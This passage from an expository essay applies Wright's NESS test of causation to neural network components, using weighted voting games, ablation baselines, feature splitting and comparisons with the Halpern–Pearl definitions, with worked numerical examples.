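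The sufficient set need not be minimal for this argument. Braham and van Hees distinguish a weak version of the test, which requires only the candidate to be necessary for the set's sufficiency, from a strong version, which requires this of every member. Felsenthal and Machover (2008) point out in *A Note on Measuring Voters' Responsibility* that the two versions are equivalent for votes. If the candidate is necessary for a set's sufficiency, we can remove unnecessary members one at a time until every remaining member is necessary. The set stays sufficient throughout, and the candidate stays necessary because the combined weight of the other members only falls. The result is a minimal sufficient set that contains the candidate.

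### A component that fails

Suppose four components have weights of 5, 5, 5 and 1, and the threshold is 10. The total is 16, so the margin is 6. The component of weight 1 is a cause only if some of the others weigh exactly 6 together, so that the total still meets the threshold when they are removed but falls below it when the 1 is removed too. Groups of fives can only weigh 0, 5, 10 or 15, so the 1 is not a cause, even though it contributed in the same direction as the others. Any two fives already meet the threshold, and adding the 1 to a single five is not enough to meet it.

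If the threshold rises to 11, the margin falls to 5 and the 1 becomes a cause. Removing one five leaves 5, 5, 1, which totals exactly 11 and would fall short without the 1. Any three of the four components now reach the threshold and no two do, so the 1 belongs to three minimal sufficient sets, just as each five does.

| Threshold | Minimal sufficient sets | Is the 1 a NESS cause? | But-for causes |
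|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Any two fives | No | None |
| 11 | Any three components | Yes | None |
| 12 to 15 | All three fives | No | The three fives |
| 16 | All four components | Yes | All four |

The 1 thus alternates between being a cause and not being one as the threshold rises. A component of weight w is a cause whenever the other components can make some total s such that the threshold is above s but no higher than s + w. For the 1, these bands of thresholds run from 0 to 1, 5 to 6, 10 to 11 and 15 to 16, and cover a quarter of the possible range. For each of the fives, the bands overlap and cover the whole range.

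When the threshold is 10, denying that the 1 is a cause is defensible on the model as described, because adding the 1 never changes the outcome, whichever of the fives are present. But this verdict depends on the exact threshold. At 10.01, the 1 would be a cause, because two fives would no longer be enough. The verdict also depends on whether one may split a component into parts. Wright could count the 1 as a cause even at 10 by including only four-fifths of one of the fives in the set, as he did with the larger polluter's discharges.

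Adding components can also make weak ones NESS causes, even though it makes it harder for a component to be a but-for cause. If the threshold stays at 10 and we add four more components of weight 1, for five in all, then one component of weight 5 and the five of weight 1 add up to exactly 10, so each of the weak components is now a cause. With only four of them, the total would be 9, and none of the four would be a cause.

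Wright requires existing conditions, so the set may include only components that were active. Suppose the layer has another component that would have added 4 but was off in this run. With the original four weights and a threshold of 10, the 1 would be needed in the set 5, 4, 1, but that set doesn't count because the 4 was off. Felsenthal and Machover discuss whether to allow such sets in voting. They think the answer may depend on whether a "no" vote is an act like a "yes" vote or merely a failure to act, though they lean towards counting only the people who voted "yes".

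### The heaviest component always passes

A layer that produces an output in this way has at least one NESS cause. If ablating every component would remove the output, the heaviest component is always a cause.

To prove this, we ablate the other components one at a time, in any order. The total weight removed starts at zero, which is within the margin. If ablating the next component would take the total over the margin, we stop before ablating it. The heaviest component weighs at least as much as that component, so ablating the heaviest one instead would also take the total over the margin, and it passes the test. If the total never goes over the margin, we continue until only the heaviest component is left. Ablating it then empties the layer, which removes the output, so it passes in this case too.

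The result for equal votes follows because every component then ties for heaviest. The condition about ablating everything is necessary because, if earlier layers already give the output enough support, the empty set is sufficient and no component in this layer is a cause.

A similar argument shows that whenever a component passes, every heavier component also passes. Suppose the lighter one passes because of a set F. If the heavier one is outside F, the same F works for it. If it is inside F, replacing it with the lighter one makes the set lighter, so the set still fits within the margin. Adding the heavier component to this new set gives the same total as adding the lighter one to F, which was over the margin. Any components that fail the test are therefore the lightest ones.

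### Why almost everything passes in a large layer

To find how many components can fail the test, we start with a candidate that fails and ablate the components heavier than it, again one at a time. Eventually we must reach a heavier component whose weight exceeds the remaining margin, because otherwise the argument above would make the candidate a cause. We stop before ablating that component.

The next step is to ablate all the other components that are no heavier than the candidate. None of them can take the total over the margin, because the candidate, which weighs at least as much, would do the same in its place and so pass the test. The candidate must also fit within the margin, or it would pass. So the candidate and these components fit together into a gap smaller than the weight of one heavier component. All the failing components together therefore weigh less than the heaviest component.

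This limit is strong when a layer has hundreds of components and none is dominant. If the heaviest supplies 2 per cent of the total weight, the components that fail the test together supply less than 2 per cent. If the heads' contributions in Gao and Gao's labelling task added up and all supported the answer, any heads that failed would together contribute less than 0.2 nats, because no single head contributed more than that.

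Usually even fewer components fail the test than this limit allows, because hundreds of varied weights can combine to make almost any total. Suppose 300 components have weights of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 300, which add up to 45,150. Even the component of weight 1 is a cause at every whole-number threshold from 1 to 45,150 except 2 and 45,149, because some group of the other components adds up to exactly 1 less than the threshold. The other 299 components are heavier, so they pass at those thresholds too.

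The American Electoral College is a real example of voting with unequal weights. Matsui and Matsui treat it as 51 voters, using figures from the 1990s, when the largest had 54 votes, the smallest had 3, and a candidate needed 270 to win. There are 51,476,401,254,318 minimal sufficient sets, and each voter is in some of them. If a candidate had won all 51, Wright's test would have counted even those with three votes as causes of the victory, although the candidate would have had 268 more votes than needed.

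The weights need to vary as well as be numerous, though. Matsui and Matsui give examples with n voters, where one has weight 1, the others each have weight 10, and the threshold is 5n − 4. With four voters the threshold is 16, so any two voters of weight 10 are enough and the small voter is never needed. With five voters the threshold is 21, so two voters of weight 10 fall short by 1, and the small voter counts for as much as any other. The small voter matters only when n is odd, however large n is.

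A network's smallest components can be in a similar position. If one of them only just brings a set of components up to the threshold, a slight change to the input, or to the baseline value the researcher uses, could move the threshold enough to change whether that component passes the test. The result for the heaviest components is much more secure, since the proof that the heaviest passes doesn't depend on where the threshold lies, as long as ablating everything removes the output.

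### Dummy players

Game theorists call a component that fails the NESS test a *dummy*. In a *weighted voting game*, each player has a number of votes, and a coalition wins if its votes reach a quota. *False name manipulations in weighted voting games* (2009) mentions that the same structure appears in threshold logic and neuroscience. A player is a dummy if adding it to a losing coalition never makes that coalition win. *Complexity of comparison of influence of players in simple games* (Aziz, 2008) proves that this holds exactly when the player belongs to no minimal winning coalition. If the players are the components that were present, the minimal winning coalitions are the minimal sufficient sets, so the dummies are exactly the components that are not NESS causes.

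Other terms in Aziz's paper correspond to more familiar tests of causation:

| Voting term | Condition on the component's weight, w | Causal status |
|---|---|---|
| Passer | w is at least q | Sufficient alone |
| Vetoer | w is more than m | But-for cause |
| Dummy | No set of others weighs at most m but more than m with w added | Not a NESS cause |

A single comparison identifies a passer or a vetoer, but checking whether a component is a dummy may require a search through combinations of the others. Prasad and Kelly (1990), in *NP-completeness of some problems concerning voting games*, proved that deciding whether a player has any power is NP-complete. This means that a proposed set showing that the player matters is easy to check, but no method can find such a set quickly in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Counting all the sets in which a player is needed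 is #P-complete, a class of counting problems that researchers generally consider harder still.

Matsui and Matsui (1998), in *NP-completeness for Calculating Power Indices of Weighted Majority Games*, give a short proof that deciding whether the lightest player matters is NP-complete. They start with the well-known NP-complete problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers with an even sum can be split into two groups with equal sums. They use the numbers as voting weights, add a voter of weight 1, and set the threshold at half the original sum plus 1. The added voter matters only if the weights of some of the others add up to exactly half the original sum, which is the same as splitting the numbers equally.

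Suppose four voters have weights of 3, 5, 6 and 8, and an extra voter has a weight of 1. Half the sum of the four weights is 11, and the threshold is 12. Since 3 and 8 add up to 11, the extra voter can bring them to the threshold, so it is a cause. If the 8 is replaced by a 10, half the sum becomes 12 and the threshold 13. No group of the four numbers adds up to 12, so the extra voter is a dummy. A method that could always tell quickly whether the lightest component is a cause could therefore also tell quickly whether any list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums.

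### Finding the dummies in practice

The difficulty is much less serious when the weights are whole numbers of moderate size. Dynamic programming avoids listing every combination by keeping a list of the totals below q that the components can make. The list starts with 0. For each component in turn, the method adds its weight to every total already on the list and records any new totals below q. To test a candidate of weight w, the method builds the list from all the other components and checks whether it includes a total from q − w to q − 1.

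With three components of weight 5 and a threshold of 10, the combined weights that fall short of the threshold are 0 and 5. A component of weight 1 needs the others to total 9 to reach the threshold, so it fails the test. With a threshold of 11, the combined weights that fall short are 0, 5 and 10. The component now needs a total of 10, so it passes.

Matsui and Matsui's survey gives a method for finding all the dummies in one pass, from the heaviest component to the lightest. For each component, the method finds the largest total below q that the heavier ones can make, then adds the weights of that component and all the lighter ones. If the result is below q, that component and all the lighter ones are dummies. The number of steps is roughly proportional to the number of components times q. *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series* (Kakimura and Terai,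 2025) gives a faster method, which calculates the fraction of all coalitions in which each player is needed to win. For n players, it takes on the order of n + q log q steps. The fraction is zero only for dummies, so it identifies them and also shows how often the other players are needed.

These methods don't contradict the hardness result, because q grows tenfold with every extra digit of precision. In a layer of 300 components with a threshold of 20 logits, rounding the weights to thousandths of a logit makes q equal to 20,000, and the one-pass method takes about six million steps, which a computer can do quickly. But each rounding can be off by half a thousandth, so the errors in a sum of 300 weights could reach 0.15 logits, which could give the wrong answer for components near the borderline.

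Treating only the members of one minimal sufficient set as causes can miss other causes. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard greedy search for such sets among a network's input features. The search starts with every feature and removes each one in turn if the rest are still sufficient without it. The paper also gives a fast way to find the smallest sufficient set in networks that add up a separate contribution from each feature. A small set like this may explain an output well, but in the nine-component vote, every such search leaves out three causes.

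Searching for the smallest sufficient set is especially likely to leave out weak contributors. Felsenthal and Machover give an example with weights of 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 and a threshold of 11. The smallest sufficient set contains just the 6 and the 5, but the 6 and the five 1s also add up to 11, and removing any member of that set would bring its total below the threshold. All seven components are therefore NESS causes, though only the 6 is a but-for cause.

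Wright's test makes every contributor a cause when all votes are equal, no matter how many more contributors there are than the output needs. When votes are unequal, a weak contributor is a cause only if some set of the others falls short of the threshold by an amount its vote can make up. In a large layer with varied weights, such a set nearly always exists.

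## How the choice of effect, values and units changes the verdict

The calculations so far assume a yes-or-no effect, components that are either at their actual value or at zero, and a fixed list of components. A researcher chooses all three, and different choices can change which components count as causes in the same run of the same network.

### The score or the token

The nine-component vote is a problem for the but-for test when the effect is defined as the token winning. If the effect is instead that the token's score is exactly 9, all nine components are but-for causes, because removing any one lowers the score to 8. The NESS test gives the same result, because fixing eight of the components leaves the score at either 8 or 9, and only all nine together guarantee a 9. Whenever contributions add up to a score, every component whose removal changes the sum is a but-for cause of the exact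 sum. This includes components that oppose the output, since a contribution of −1 is one reason a score is 10 and not 11.

As Mueller notes, effects in networks usually add up. He also mentions David Lewis's later theory of causation as influence, in which a cause can affect how or when something happens, not only whether it happens. If two people throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, either rock alone would have shattered it, but the pieces would have landed differently.

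Wright rejects attempts to save the law's but-for test by describing the injury in more detail. Suppose two hunters each fire a fatal shot at the same victim. Both shots are but-for causes of "death by two bullets", but only because the description already includes both bullets. The same method would make the victim's clothing a cause of "death while wearing pink suspenders". Wright says the legally relevant injury is death itself, and the time of death matters only later, in calculating damages.

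The complaint about tailored descriptions doesn't apply to an exact score, because the network computes that score anyway, but asking what caused the exact score is sometimes still the wrong question. Someone who gets a dangerous answer from a model wants to know why it gave that answer, and a score of 8 would have produced the same answer.

Even with a continuous effect, the verdict depends on the scale. Suppose nine components each add 1 nat to a token's lead over its only rival. Removing one cuts the lead by a ninth, from 9 nats to 8. But the token's probability falls only from 99.988 to 99.966 per cent, so a researcher who measures probability could easily conclude that the component does almost nothing. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) describes a widely used automatic method for finding circuits (the parts of a network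 responsible for a task) as sensitive to the choice of metric.

Mueller objected to relying on continuous measures because circuit methods usually apply a cutoff to them. In the additive case, a cutoff of δ creates a new yes-or-no effect with that margin: the score stays at T − δ or above, where T is the full score. The but-for causes of this effect are exactly the components whose removal lowers the score by more than δ. With 300 equal voters and a cutoff of three votes, the effect is that the score stays at 297 or above. No single voter is a but-for cause of this, but removing any four would bring the score down to 296, so all 300 are NESS causes.

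The effect also depends on which alternatives to the output one considers. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, discuss a man who dies suddenly just before his eightieth birthday. If the effect variable has only two values, dying then and living on, his birth cannot be a cause, because both values presuppose that he was born. Researchers restrict the alternatives in a similar way when they measure the difference between two logits. After "The manager", a component that raises the logits of "is" and "are" by the same amount doesn't change the difference. It isn't a cause of "is" having a higher logit than "are", though it may well be a cause of the model producing a verb at all.

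### Which values the other components could have taken

Sufficiency is relative to a range of permitted values, so someone has to specify that range. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers, 2021) makes each variable's range part of the causal model.

Suppose three components contribute +6, +5 and −1 to a score, and the output requires a score of at least 3. The actual score is 10. If each component can only take its actual value or zero, the +6 and the +5 are each sufficient alone. With the +6 fixed, the lowest possible score is 5, and with the +5 fixed, it is 4. The −1 is not a cause at any threshold, because −1 is already the lower of its two possible values, so fixing it there never helps to guarantee the output.

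If each component could have fallen to −10, the +6 and the +5 would no longer be sufficient even together, because the third component could bring the score down to 1. All three actual values would be needed to guarantee the output. The −1 would therefore count as a cause of the output even though it lowers the score, because it could have lowered it further.

The verdict depends on how far each component could have fallen below its actual value, which we can call its drop. The earlier margin condition still holds if we replace weights with drops. Here the margin is 7, so a component is a NESS cause if some of the others have drops totalling at most 7 and adding its own drop takes the total above 7.

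| Lowest permitted value | Drops of +6, +5 and −1 | But-for causes | NESS causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero, or the actual value if that is lower | 6, 5, 0 | None | +6 and +5 |
| −2 | 8, 7, 1 | +6 | All three |
| −5 | 11, 10, 4 | +6 and +5 | +6 and +5 |
| −10 | 16, 15, 9 | All three | All three |

In the table, a component is a but-for cause if lowering it alone to the minimum permitted value would overturn the output. Lowering that minimum turns an overdetermined output into one that depends on every component. The −1 component becomes a cause when the minimum is −2, stops being one at −5 and becomes one again at −10. With a minimum of −2, it completes a set with the +6, because 6 − 1 − 2 is exactly 3. With a minimum of −5, it can no longer complete that set, and its drop of 4 is too small to overturn the output.

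When the formal test counts an opposing component as a cause, the cause is the fact that the component contributed −1. This is less absurd than it sounds, because the output did depend on that contribution being no lower. Wright quotes Mill's related remark about a sentry who leaves his post before a surprise attack. Mill says the sentry's absence produced nothing and was merely "the absence of a preventing cause", but he still includes such absences in the full set of conditions. A researcher who finds that the −1 is a cause has found an absence of this kind, and would be wrong to list the component among those that promoted the output.

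Widening a range can also remove a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock discuss soldiers who obey their highest-ranking officer. A sergeant and a major both order them to march, and they march. If each officer can only order a march or give no order, either order is sufficient alone, so both are causes under the NESS test. If the major could also have ordered something else, the sergeant's order is no longer sufficient alone, because the major could have overruled it. Adding the major's actual order makes the set sufficient, but the sergeant's order is then unnecessary, so only the major's order is a cause. The model can represent the major's higher rank only if the range includes a conflicting order.

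### Baseline values as assumptions

In network experiments, the baseline value is the alternative. Zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling (which takes the value from another input) each supply one alternative, and repeated resampling supplies a range of them.

A component that opposes the output when compared with zero can support it when compared with its average contribution. Suppose that the components contributing +6, +5 and −1 contribute +4, +1 and −3 on average. Replacing each actual value with its average lowers the score by 2, 4 and 2. If each component can take either value, all three are NESS causes. The −1 is even sufficient alone, because the score is 4 when the other two are at their averages.

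*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. Mueller makes an exception for units whose default value is zero, such as features that are off on most inputs. According to *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), setting even an irrelevant component to zero could also disrupt later components that do matter, by giving them inputs unlike any they normally receive. In its experiments, a reduced model had to keep more components to perform well under zero ablation than under mean ablation.

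Setting components to their average activations can create a combination of values that the network never produces. Mueller repeats an example of two neurons whose activations always lie on a circle, so that their average is its centre. This problem arises more often in the NESS test, because the test lets the components outside a set vary independently. Each neuron might reach its maximum on some input, but both could not do so at once. A set could therefore fail to be sufficient only because of a combination of values that no input produces.

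One alternative, optimal ablation, replaces a component's activation with the constant that least harms the model's performance. This is almost the reverse of sufficiency, which requires the output to persist even under the worst permitted values. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares the circuits found using this baseline and others, and plots the trade-off between circuit size and performance separately for each baseline.

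The clearest evidence that baselines change the verdict comes from a small transformer built from a known program. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) examines a connection in it that carries only information about the positions of tokens. The connection belongs to the correct circuit under zero ablation, which destroys that information, but not under resampling, where the original and replacement inputs have the same positions and its drop, in the terms used above, is therefore zero. The paper concludes that an optimal circuit can't be defined without specifying the ablation method. Better knowledge of the network would not have helped, since the researchers already knew the program.

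The choice of baseline may not change every result. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared resampling with zero and mean ablation in one of its experiments and found no difference that survived correction for multiple tests. It also warns that a result can be significant under one baseline but not another even when the two don't really disagree. However, the comparison had little signal, because circuit accuracy fell to between 0.33 and 0.51 under zero ablation and the effects under mean ablation were close to zero.

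### Fifteen units of effluent and thirteen

The division into components raises a different problem, which Halpern discusses using a version of Wright's two-polluter example. One polluter discharges 15 units of effluent, the other discharges 13, and 14 units are enough to cause the injury. Only the larger discharge is a but-for cause, because it was enough to cause the injury by itself and the smaller one was not.

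Halpern thinks that whether the second polluter's 13 units are a cause depends on how much the first polluter could have discharged. If the first could have discharged only 0 or 15 units, the 13 units are not a cause. If it could have discharged any whole number of units up to 15, they are a cause under the Halpern–Pearl definition, which lets us test them with the first polluter discharging, say, only 4. Halpern says that the range of possible discharges matters to the NESS test for the same reason.

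But under Beckers's version of the test, the 13 units are a cause only if we also change how we describe the first discharge, in addition to widening the range. Sufficient sets may contain only actual values, so a set can't include a first discharge of 4 when the actual discharge was 15. If a set includes the 15, it doesn't need the 13. If it leaves out the first discharge, it must be sufficient even when that discharge is 0, and the total is then too small.

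One way is to split the 15 units into parts. If each unit is a separate variable, one of them together with the 13 makes exactly 14, and the 13 are necessary for that set to be sufficient. Splitting the 15 into parts of 8 and 7 also works, since neither part is sufficient alone but either is sufficient with the 13.

The other way, Wright's, is to include in the set only the fact that the first polluter discharged "at least" a certain amount. One unit is enough here. That fact and the 13 units together guarantee a total of 14, but the fact alone does not. This works only if intermediate discharges were possible. If the first polluter could discharge only 15 units or nothing, a discharge of at least one unit must have been a discharge of 15, which is sufficient alone.

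Allowing descriptions such as "at least one unit" makes the test much more permissive, although Wright is right that they describe something that really happened. Suppose that every component can vary continuously, and that the output would disappear if they all fell to their lowest permitted values. Then every component with a drop above zero is a NESS cause, however small the drop. To see why, we can gradually lower every component except the candidate until the score is exactly at the threshold or they can go no lower. Either way, the output survives if the candidate keeps its actual value and disappears if the candidate falls to its lowest. The values we reached become the "at least" conditions for the set.

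The dummies described earlier, and the hard search for them, then disappear. The test reduces to checking whether a component's actual value was above the lowest one permitted. Under Puppe's rule, which takes a contribution whole or not at all, some weak contributors still fail, but the verdicts depend on which contributor supplied which units. Halpern's contrast between a switch and an adjustable discharge gives Wright some support, because a head's contribution can usually take intermediate values, though a feature that is off on most inputs is closer to a switch.

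### Splitting a head into features

Suppose that two attention heads contribute 15 and 13 to a score, that the output requires a score of at least 14, and that each component can take only its actual value or zero. If the components are the heads, only the first head is a cause. A researcher might instead write the first head's output as a sum of features.

| How the researcher divides the first head | But-for causes | NESS causes |
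|---|---|---|
| Not at all: 15 | The first head | The first head |
| Features of 8 and 7 | None | Both features and the second head |
| Features of 20 and −5 | The feature of 20 | The feature of 20 |

Dividing the head into features of 8 and 7 makes the second head a NESS cause, although the network hasn't changed. It also removes the only but-for cause, because the output still occurs if either feature is removed. Dividing the head into 20 and −5 also produces two features, but the verdict is different. The 20 is sufficient alone, and the second head cannot complete any sufficient set, because 13 − 5 is only 8. So the verdict depends on which features the researcher uses as well as how many.

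Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few features from a large dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue that these features are an incomplete list and can be broken down further. When they trained a second autoencoder on the features of the first, many features were combinations of simpler ones, which resembled the features of a smaller dictionary. They suggest either using other methods to find better units or choosing a dictionary size that suits the task. But if the dictionary varies with the task, a single contribution of 15 in one dictionary could be split into contributions of 8 and 7 in another.

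Some kinds of splitting do not have this effect. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) studied a head that helps a model repeat the right name from earlier in a sentence. Its autoencoders repeatedly split a single two-valued property, found in the signal that determines where the head attends, into ten or more features. These features were active on mostly separate groups of sentences, so any one sentence would usually activate only one of them, just as it would activate one feature for that property in a simpler dictionary. This kind of splitting would therefore change which feature is named as the cause without changing the number of parts in the sum.

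Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain why reconstructing activations well doesn't establish which features are the right ones. If an autoencoder's features are mixed together and the mixing is reversed during reconstruction, the result is just as accurate. Preferring few active features rules out some alternatives, but several sparse solutions can still score about equally well. Joshi and colleagues call a quantity identifiable only if it is the same in every explanation that fits the evidence equally well. By that standard, if one good dictionary gives 8 and 7 and another gives 20 and −5, the evidence doesn't identify whether the second head is a cause.

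### Whether the known equations settle the choice

Halpern and Hitchcock argue that the equations in a causal model are objective once someone has chosen the variables, but that no set of variables is uniquely correct. In most causal disputes the equations are uncertain too. A neural network researcher knows all the equations, but on Halpern and Hitchcock's view they don't determine the right effect, values and units.

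If a model always outputs the token with the highest logit, the threshold is part of the program, not something the researcher imposed. Whether the model outputs a particular token is therefore a yes-or-no effect, even if the researcher also has good reasons to study the token's logit.

The equations help much less with permitted values. Given the weights and the input, each component can take only the value it did take. Any other value requires a different input or an intervention. The network's design does set some limits. An attention head's output is a weighted average of vectors from different positions in the text, so if we hold those vectors fixed, its contribution must lie between the lowest and the highest that any one position would give. If one position would have given −10, then −10 is at least possible in the sense that the head could have attended there. But we can't determine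 from the equations whether we should use that sense of "possible".

Heads and neurons are better candidates for units than an arbitrary mixture, because a network's code computes them as separate steps. But a description in terms of heads and one in terms of neurons can both be exactly correct. Halpern regards it as an advantage that his framework turns disputes about causes into disputes about which model represents the world better. That helps less here than with two conflicting accounts of a road accident, because both descriptions of the computation can be exact.

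Halpern and Hitchcock also suggest checking a verdict by adding more and more variables to see whether it stops changing. If it does, that is a strong reason to accept it. However, *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) constructs an endless series of models, each extending the last without contradicting it, in which the Halpern–Pearl verdict on the same candidate keeps switching between yes and no.

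The researcher's purpose is therefore the best guide. Someone who wants to delete heads to make a model faster should treat heads as the units and use whatever value will replace them. Someone who wants to know why a model answered "Rome" and not "Paris" should use values from a prompt about the Louvre. Both can get definite answers, though to different questions.

In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) want researchers to state the assumptions behind their causal claims, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if it failed. None of the ten papers they examined closely had a section on such assumptions, and two people who coded thirty papers from titles and abstracts found no sign of one. For a NESS verdict, the obvious assumption to test is the range of permitted values. In the three-component example, the +6 and the +5 are causes under every range considered here, but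 the −1 is a cause under only some.

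## Sufficient sets compared with Halpern–Pearl contingencies

Both the NESS test and the Halpern–Pearl definitions involve imagining components at values they did not have, but for different purposes. Under the NESS test, we vary the components outside a set to check that the set guarantees the output. Under a Halpern–Pearl definition, we change other components to find a situation, called a contingency, in which the output depends on the candidate cause. When two fires burn down a house, for example, the contingency is that nobody lit the second fire. The house then burns down only if the first fire burns, so the first fire is a cause.

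Halpern and Pearl published a definition that limited the contingency in 2001 and tightened those limits in 2005. Halpern proposed a simpler definition in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015).

### The three definitions

All three definitions share an outline, in which AC stands for "actual cause":

- **AC1.** The candidate and the effect both actually happened.
- **AC2.** The effect depends on the candidate under a permitted contingency.
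- **AC3.** The candidate is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it meets AC2.

A candidate can be one component's value or several components' values together. The definitions differ only in AC2.

Under the 2001 definition, we divide the model's variables into two groups. One group, Z, contains the candidate, the effect and any other variables we choose to leave alone. The other group, W, contains the rest, and we may give these any permitted values, whether or not they actually had them. The contingency is acceptable if two conditions hold:

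- **(a)** With W at the chosen values, changing the candidate to some other value prevents the effect.
- **(b)** With W at the chosen values and the candidate at its actual value, the effect occurs. It still occurs if we also reset any of the other variables in Z to their actual values.

Condition (a) is the but-for test applied under the contingency. In *Pearl on Actual Causation*, Hitchcock (2021) explains condition (b) as a limit on how far the change to W may interfere with the process leading from the candidate cause to the effect.

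In the nine-component vote, suppose W contains three of the eight components other than the candidate, and these three are ablated. Ablating the candidate as well leaves five votes, and the output disappears, so (a) holds. Restoring the candidate gives six votes, and the output returns. The other five components already have their actual values, so resetting them changes nothing, and (b) holds too. The same steps work for any candidate, so each of the nine components is a cause.

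The 2005 definition keeps (a) but strengthens (b) by requiring that the effect also occur when we make any subset of the changes to W. With the candidate present, at least six votes remain however many of the three companions we ablate. The output therefore always appears, and all nine components are still causes.

The 2015 definition replaces both conditions with one. We change the candidate, hold any other variables we like at their *actual* values, and check whether the effect disappears. The variables we don't hold can change only as a result of changing the candidate.

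Changing one component's vote leaves eight votes, so no single component is a cause under the 2015 definition. Changing any three leaves six votes, which is still enough for the outcome, but changing any four leaves only five, so every group of four is a joint cause. There are 126 such groups, and each component belongs to 56 of them. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* notes that what people ordinarily call a cause is often only part of a cause under this definition. Beckers follows Halpern's later suggestion of treating any part of a cause as a cause, which makes all nine components causes again.

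Holding variables at their actual values makes no difference in a single layer, where no component affects another, but it can matter elsewhere. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank that denies loans to all women and checks credit scores only for men. The bank rejects Alice, who has bad credit. If she had been a man, the bank would have checked her score and rejected her anyway, so her gender fails the but-for test. But she never actually failed a credit check. If we hold that fact fixed and change her gender, she gets the loan, so her gender is a cause. Her credit score is not a cause, because the bank doesn't check women's scores.

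| Test | Values we may give to other variables | When the candidate is present, the output must survive | Causes in the nine-component vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Any permitted values for W | The whole change to W | Each component |
| 2005 | Any permitted values for W | The whole change and every part of it | Each component |
| 2015 | Actual values only | No further condition | Each group of four |
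| NESS | Actual values inside the set, all permitted values outside it | Every combination of values outside the set | Each component |

A NESS set in this vote consists of six votes that components actually cast, whereas the 2001 and 2005 contingencies silence three components that actually voted. Wright's test also departs from the facts, because checking that six votes are sufficient requires imagining the other three components silent. The more important difference is that a sufficient set must guarantee the output under *every* permitted combination of values outside it, while a contingency only has to work for *some* values we choose, along with the resets and partial changes that (b) requires.

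### Sets of six and sets of four

Despite this difference, the NESS test agrees with the 2005 and 2015 definitions for any single layer in which every component was on and ablation was the only alternative. This follows from the duality between sufficient sets and flipping sets.

In such a layer, a set of components is sufficient exactly when it shares at least one member with every flipping set. If a flipping set lay outside it, ablating that flipping set would remove the output even though the original set was intact. If every flipping set overlaps with it, no ablation outside it can remove the output. In the vote, any four of the nine components form a flipping set. Any six components are therefore sufficient, because only three remain outside, but five are not, because the other four form a flipping set.

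Du and Chen's result, that a component is a NESS cause exactly when it belongs to a minimal flipping set, therefore holds here even if some components oppose the output. If component C belongs to a minimal flipping set B, then C and all the components outside B together form a sufficient set. Any flipping set that shared no component with this set would have to lie inside B and exclude C, which is impossible because B is minimal. Without C, the set is no longer sufficient, because it contains no component of B. In the vote, the five components outside a group of four, plus one of the four, form a sufficient set of six.

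Suppose instead that C is necessary for the sufficiency of a set S. Since S is not sufficient without C, some flipping set contains no member of S except C. Any minimal flipping set within it must still contain C, because every flipping set contains at least one member of each sufficient set. So C belongs to a minimal flipping set.

The minimal flipping sets are exactly the joint causes of the 2015 definition. In the 2005 definition, a contingency amounts to a group F of components that we can ablate, in whole or in part, without losing the output while the candidate is present. Ablating F and the candidate together removes the output. If the candidate belongs to a minimal flipping set, the other members form such a group. Conversely, for any such group F, the components outside F form a sufficient set that would not be sufficient without the candidate.

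The tests therefore reject the same components too. For example, the component of weight 1 beside three components of weight 5 fails the NESS test at a threshold of 10. Ablating two of the fives removes the output, but ablating one five and the 1 does not, so the 1 belongs to no minimal flipping set. This means it is neither a cause under the 2005 Halpern–Pearl definition nor part of a cause under the 2015 definition.

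Duality is also useful in practice because sufficient sets and flipping sets can differ greatly in size. For k equal votes and a threshold of q, a minimal sufficient set has q members and a minimal flipping set has k − q + 1. If 300 components vote and the output needs 298 votes, ablating three components is a much easier way to show that a component is a cause than testing a set of 298.

All of these tests require only that one suitable set or contingency exists. Urbaniak and colleagues object that checking the 2015 definition exactly can require searching exponentially many choices of variables to hold fixed, and that one suitable choice is enough, however freakish the circumstances. In their example, someone who drops a lit match beside a fuel pump gets the same verdict as someone who drops one two hundred feet away. The distant match ignites the tail of a passing squirrel, which runs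 to the gas station and starts a fire there.

They instead average over many choices, sampled with weights that the analyst sets. They prove that, under certain conditions, this average is above zero exactly when the candidate is a cause in Halpern's sense. Averaging can distinguish a direct route from a fluke, but under those conditions it does not change which candidates count as causes. As a remedy, Halpern had earlier suggested excluding contingencies less normal than what actually happened.

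### When the contingency also removes an opponent

The 2001 definition does not fit this pattern when some components oppose the output. Suppose three components contribute +1, +10 and −8 to a score, and the output needs a score of at least 1.

| Components present | Score | Does the output appear? |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 3 | Yes |
| +10 and −8 | 2 | Yes |
| +1 and −8 | −7 | No |
| +1 only | 1 | Yes |
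| None | 0 | No |

Under the 2001 definition, the +1 is a cause because, with the other two components ablated, the output appears with the +1 and disappears without it. But the 2005 definition also requires the output to survive when only one of those two components is ablated. Ablating the +10 alone leaves a score of −7 and removes the output, so the contingency fails. No other contingency works, because the output doesn't depend on the +1 while the +10 is present.

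The NESS test agrees with the 2005 definition. The +10 alone guarantees a score of at least 2, so no set that includes it needs the +1. Without the +10, the +1 cannot guarantee the output, because the −8 might be present. The +10 is therefore the only NESS cause.

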